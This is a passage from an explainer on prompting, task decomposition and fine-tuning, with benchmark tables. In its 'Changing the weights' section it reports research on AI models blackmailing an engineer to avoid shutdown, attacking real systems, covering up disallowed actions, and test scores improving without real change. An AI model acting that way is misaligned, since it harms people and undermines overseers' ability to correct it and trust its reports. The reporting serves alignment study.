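One resulting guideline for Python tasks lists function names, parameter order, return values and whether a function changes its input. It also recommends one to three examples that settle tricky behaviour, such as what happens at a boundary. The guidelines for maths cover the given numbers and constraints, and the one for medicine covers details such as examination findings and laboratory values.

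The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini solved. The last row uses the benchmarks' own complete questions.

| Prompt | Maths (MMLU) | Word problems (GSM8K) | Medicine (MediQ) | Python (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 24.8 | 1.1 | 87.7 | 33.9 |
| Best automatically optimised prompt | 45.5 | 4.2 | 87.9 | 37.8 |
| Rewritten without a guideline | 54.6 | 8.9 | 74.9 | 49.7 |
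| Rewritten with a guideline | 89.1 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 87.6 |
| Complete question | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 77.0 |

Rewriting with a guideline gained 15.5 to 81.7 percentage points over rewriting without one. For Qwen3 32B, the gains were 10.3 to 71.4 points. On the medical questions, however, rewriting without a guideline made results worse, and rewriting with one improved on the original incomplete question by only 2.7 points.

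Automatic optimisers searched for better instructions, and in one case better examples, but could not recover facts specific to each question. After one optimiser was applied, GPT-4.1-mini mostly switched from pointing out missing information to guessing. The share of word problems it declined to answer fell from 94.6% to 15.8%, but it still solved only about 1% of the problems.

This is the strongest evidence that the right added specification helps, because the solver stayed the same and only the prompt changed. It doesn't show how much real users would gain, because a model that could see the reference answers wrote the added specification. Richter and colleagues call the results an upper bound.

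Some of the added information also goes beyond what a user would know. The medical guideline includes part of the diagnosis, the link between a kidney disease and an aneurysm that presses on a nerve. The Python guideline for the incomplete tasks calls for the exact logic of the reference program. That helps explain why the rewritten Python prompts did better than the complete descriptions, which leave out oddities that the tests check, such as returning None for an empty string.

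### Having the model ask

The same guidelines can help a model identify missing information. Richter and colleagues put them in the solver's system prompt as a checklist and let it question a simulated user that had the reference answer but was told to reveal only what the solver asked for. After ten turns, success rose by about 33 points on the Python tasks and 14 points on the word problems.

The difference may reflect whether the model already detected that information was missing. Without a checklist, GPT-4.1-mini declined almost all the incomplete word problems but none of the incomplete Python tasks, which looked complete enough to attempt.

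A checklist can also raise points on which all of a model's samples agree, which the questions in Richter and Papadakis's simulation could not. But this kind of checklist requires solved tasks of the same type. AGOPS used 60 for the maths questions and 590 for Python, so the method suits a company with many similar requests better than a person with an unusual one. The simulated user also had the answer at hand, but a real user may not know it or may get it wrong.

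### Splitting a new task into familiar steps

Tong and colleagues show how a model that lacks the family's scoring rule could still follow it using skills it already has. Each scored hand in the prompt would include the plain total and whether there is a pair, as well as the final score. The model would then work through a new hand one step at a time, and would only have to identify a familiar task at each step.

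For a plan with K steps and N worked examples, their bound is

error ≤ Σ (β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k)

where the sum runs over the steps, and each step has its own rate α_k, factor β_k and gap ε_k, with the same meanings as in their earlier bound. The prior probability of the whole task does not appear, so it can be zero.

Splitting a task may help little if one step remains difficult. Suppose every β is 1, two steps have a rate of 0.5, and a third has a rate of 0.05. After 20 examples, the first two together contribute less than 0.0001 to the bound, while the third contributes 0.37. Splitting the task further helps if it makes the difficult step easier to identify, but each extra step adds a chance of error.

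Tong and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on three tasks: x + 1, 2x and x − 3, all modulo 17. The new task was 2x − 1, the result of applying the three in that order. A second plan of equal length gave the same result, but its first two steps, x + 2 and 2x − 2, never occurred in training. The table shows the average probability of a wrong answer.

| Worked examples | Answering directly | Familiar steps | Unfamiliar steps |
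|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

After 64 examples of the whole task, a model that answered directly did no better than random guessing, which would be wrong 94.1% of the time. With familiar steps, the same number of examples nearly eliminated the error. Writing out intermediate results was not enough when the plan was unfamiliar.

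The error stayed below the sum of the step errors in all 840 measurements, but this is weak evidence for the theory, because a chain in which every step is right can't give a wrong answer. The rapid fall in the step errors is more informative.

A second experiment used Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters that could already add numbers of up to five digits. The researchers trained it on six-digit addition. The new task was to add seven-digit numbers, such as 1,234,561 and 1,323,212.

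The supported plan splits off the last digits, adds 123,456 and 132,321, multiplies that sum by 10, adds the last digits, 1 and 2, separately, and combines the two results. It did substantially better than answering directly. The early steps were almost always right, and most errors came when the model combined the results.

The other plan splits off the millions, adding 1,000,000 to 1,000,000 and 234,561 to 323,212, then combines the sums. The plan is arithmetically correct, but the model did worse with it than when it answered directly, and each step was less reliable than the one before.

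This comparison is less clean than the one with modular arithmetic. The researchers gave the model 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the supported plan and none for those in the other plan, so the difference reflects training as well as the choice of steps. Still, a user who asks a model to work step by step should check that it can do each step on its own.

The researchers supplied the plan in both experiments, and the theory does not cover how to find one. The family could write down the steps of its rule, but someone who recognises good writing without being able to explain why cannot split the task this way.

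### Changing the weights

If no combination of familiar steps produces the intended behaviour, changing the weights may be the only option. In the earlier coin experiments, weight tuning reached a target that neither ordinary nor soft prompts could. The evidence below concerns how developers train language models rather than how users prompt them, but the question is still whether examples teach the intended rule or a narrower one.

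*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could reach a goal by misbehaving, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes the failures largely to the prior. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in these dilemmas the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

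Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%.

A different dataset matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never practises the test situation. This dataset also gave the best overall score on a separate automated audit. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. That training improved the test score but made the test less useful for finding the wider problem.

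Refusals alone may fit many rules, including a narrow one about this type of trap, and the reasons may rule some of those out. But the advice data differed in other ways too, including a final rewrite of its responses to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the advice format alone was not enough.

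The researchers also tried to change the prior directly by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers used Anthropic's own tests and mainly its small and medium-sized models, and they say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

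Later reports are more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

The effect may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which training for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour broadly. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the effect was much weaker in the others they tried. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

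### Finding out that the model has the wrong task

Users can apply the same lesson on a small scale by testing a prompt on cases that it doesn't contain. The choice of cases matters more than their number. If two readings of a task differ on 5% of inputs, ten random cases have a 60% chance of including none of those inputs, and 50 have an 8% chance. One case chosen because the readings differ on it is enough to tell them apart. For example, Canada distinguishes "capital" from "largest city" because the answers are Ottawa and Toronto.

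For the card game, the family should hold back at least one hand with a pair and one without. A model that always just adds gets the hand with a pair wrong, and one that doubles everything gets the other hand wrong. Sampling the model's answer to the same hand several times would reveal neither mistake if the model applied the same rule each time.

The effect of adding examples can help identify why the model failed. Suppose it fails on a hand with a pair, and the family adds several such hands to the prompt. If the model then scores new hands correctly, both with and without pairs, the earlier examples were probably too few or too ambiguous. If it now gets pairs right but starts doubling hands without one, it has probably moved from one wrong rule to another, and more examples of either kind won't help. Each round needs new test hands, because a hand already in the prompt doesn't test whether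 the model has learned the rule.

A second check compares the model's predictions with the actual scores. The family can show a few scored hands, ask for the score of the next one, reveal the answer, and repeat. The earlier idealised learner assigned only a 5% chance to an example contradicting its rule. Once it has settled on plain adding, if three of the next ten hands contain a pair, those three will contradict it. If its rule and error rate were right, three or more contradictions in ten hands would occur only about 1% of the time. The learner's near-certainty does not reveal this mismatch, but a list of its wrong predictions does. The list also points to the missing condition, because every hand on it contains a pair.

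Less obvious misfits take longer to detect. After 20 flips of the real 60% coin, the earlier learner with the 20% and 70% coins is typically more than 99.9% sure of the 70% coin. But the number of heads is not, on average, two standard deviations below what the 70% coin would produce until about 84 flips. A model can therefore become confident well before its user has enough examples to see that something is wrong.

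This second check also covers only the kinds of input it includes. The straight line that fits squares between 0 and 1 would pass almost any check on that range and still fail badly at 3. If the model will handle larger numbers, long documents or rare cases, the user has to test those directly.

### Combining several prompts

Some target behaviours can't be produced by any single prompt, even though the model can do every part of them. The shop whose customers want either short or full answers is one example. In the coin version, a model is trained on coins of every bias, and no sequence of heads and tails can prompt it to represent a source whose coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time.

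Two prompts can represent it. One contains a long record from the 20% coin and the other a long record from the 80% coin. The user runs the model with each, gives both equal weight, and averages their predictions. After each flip, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that this prompt's prediction gave to the flip

The table compares this mixture with the unprompted model on typical records from the 80% coin. It assumes that the records in the two prompts are long enough to keep the prompted predictions at 20% and 80%.

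| Flips | Heads | Two prompts combined | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 79.1% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 8 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 80.0% | 77.3% |

The combined prediction exactly matches that of an ideal learner that knows there are only two coins. The weights have to change with the evidence, because a fixed equal average would predict 50% forever and lose 0.28 bits on every flip. Its total loss would soon exceed that of using no prompt.

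The shop could do the same with one prompt for each style, using the customer's messages to update the weight given to each prompt. If it can't read the model's probabilities, it could start with either style and switch if the customer clearly prefers the other. It would write each reply in one style, because an average of a short answer and a long one wouldn't be useful to anyone.

Mixing prompts doesn't solve every problem of this kind. One prompt could make a model add up card values and another could make it double the total, but no weighting of the two that stays fixed across hands gives the family's rule. Something has to check each hand for a pair and then choose the prompt, which turns the mixture into a plan with steps.
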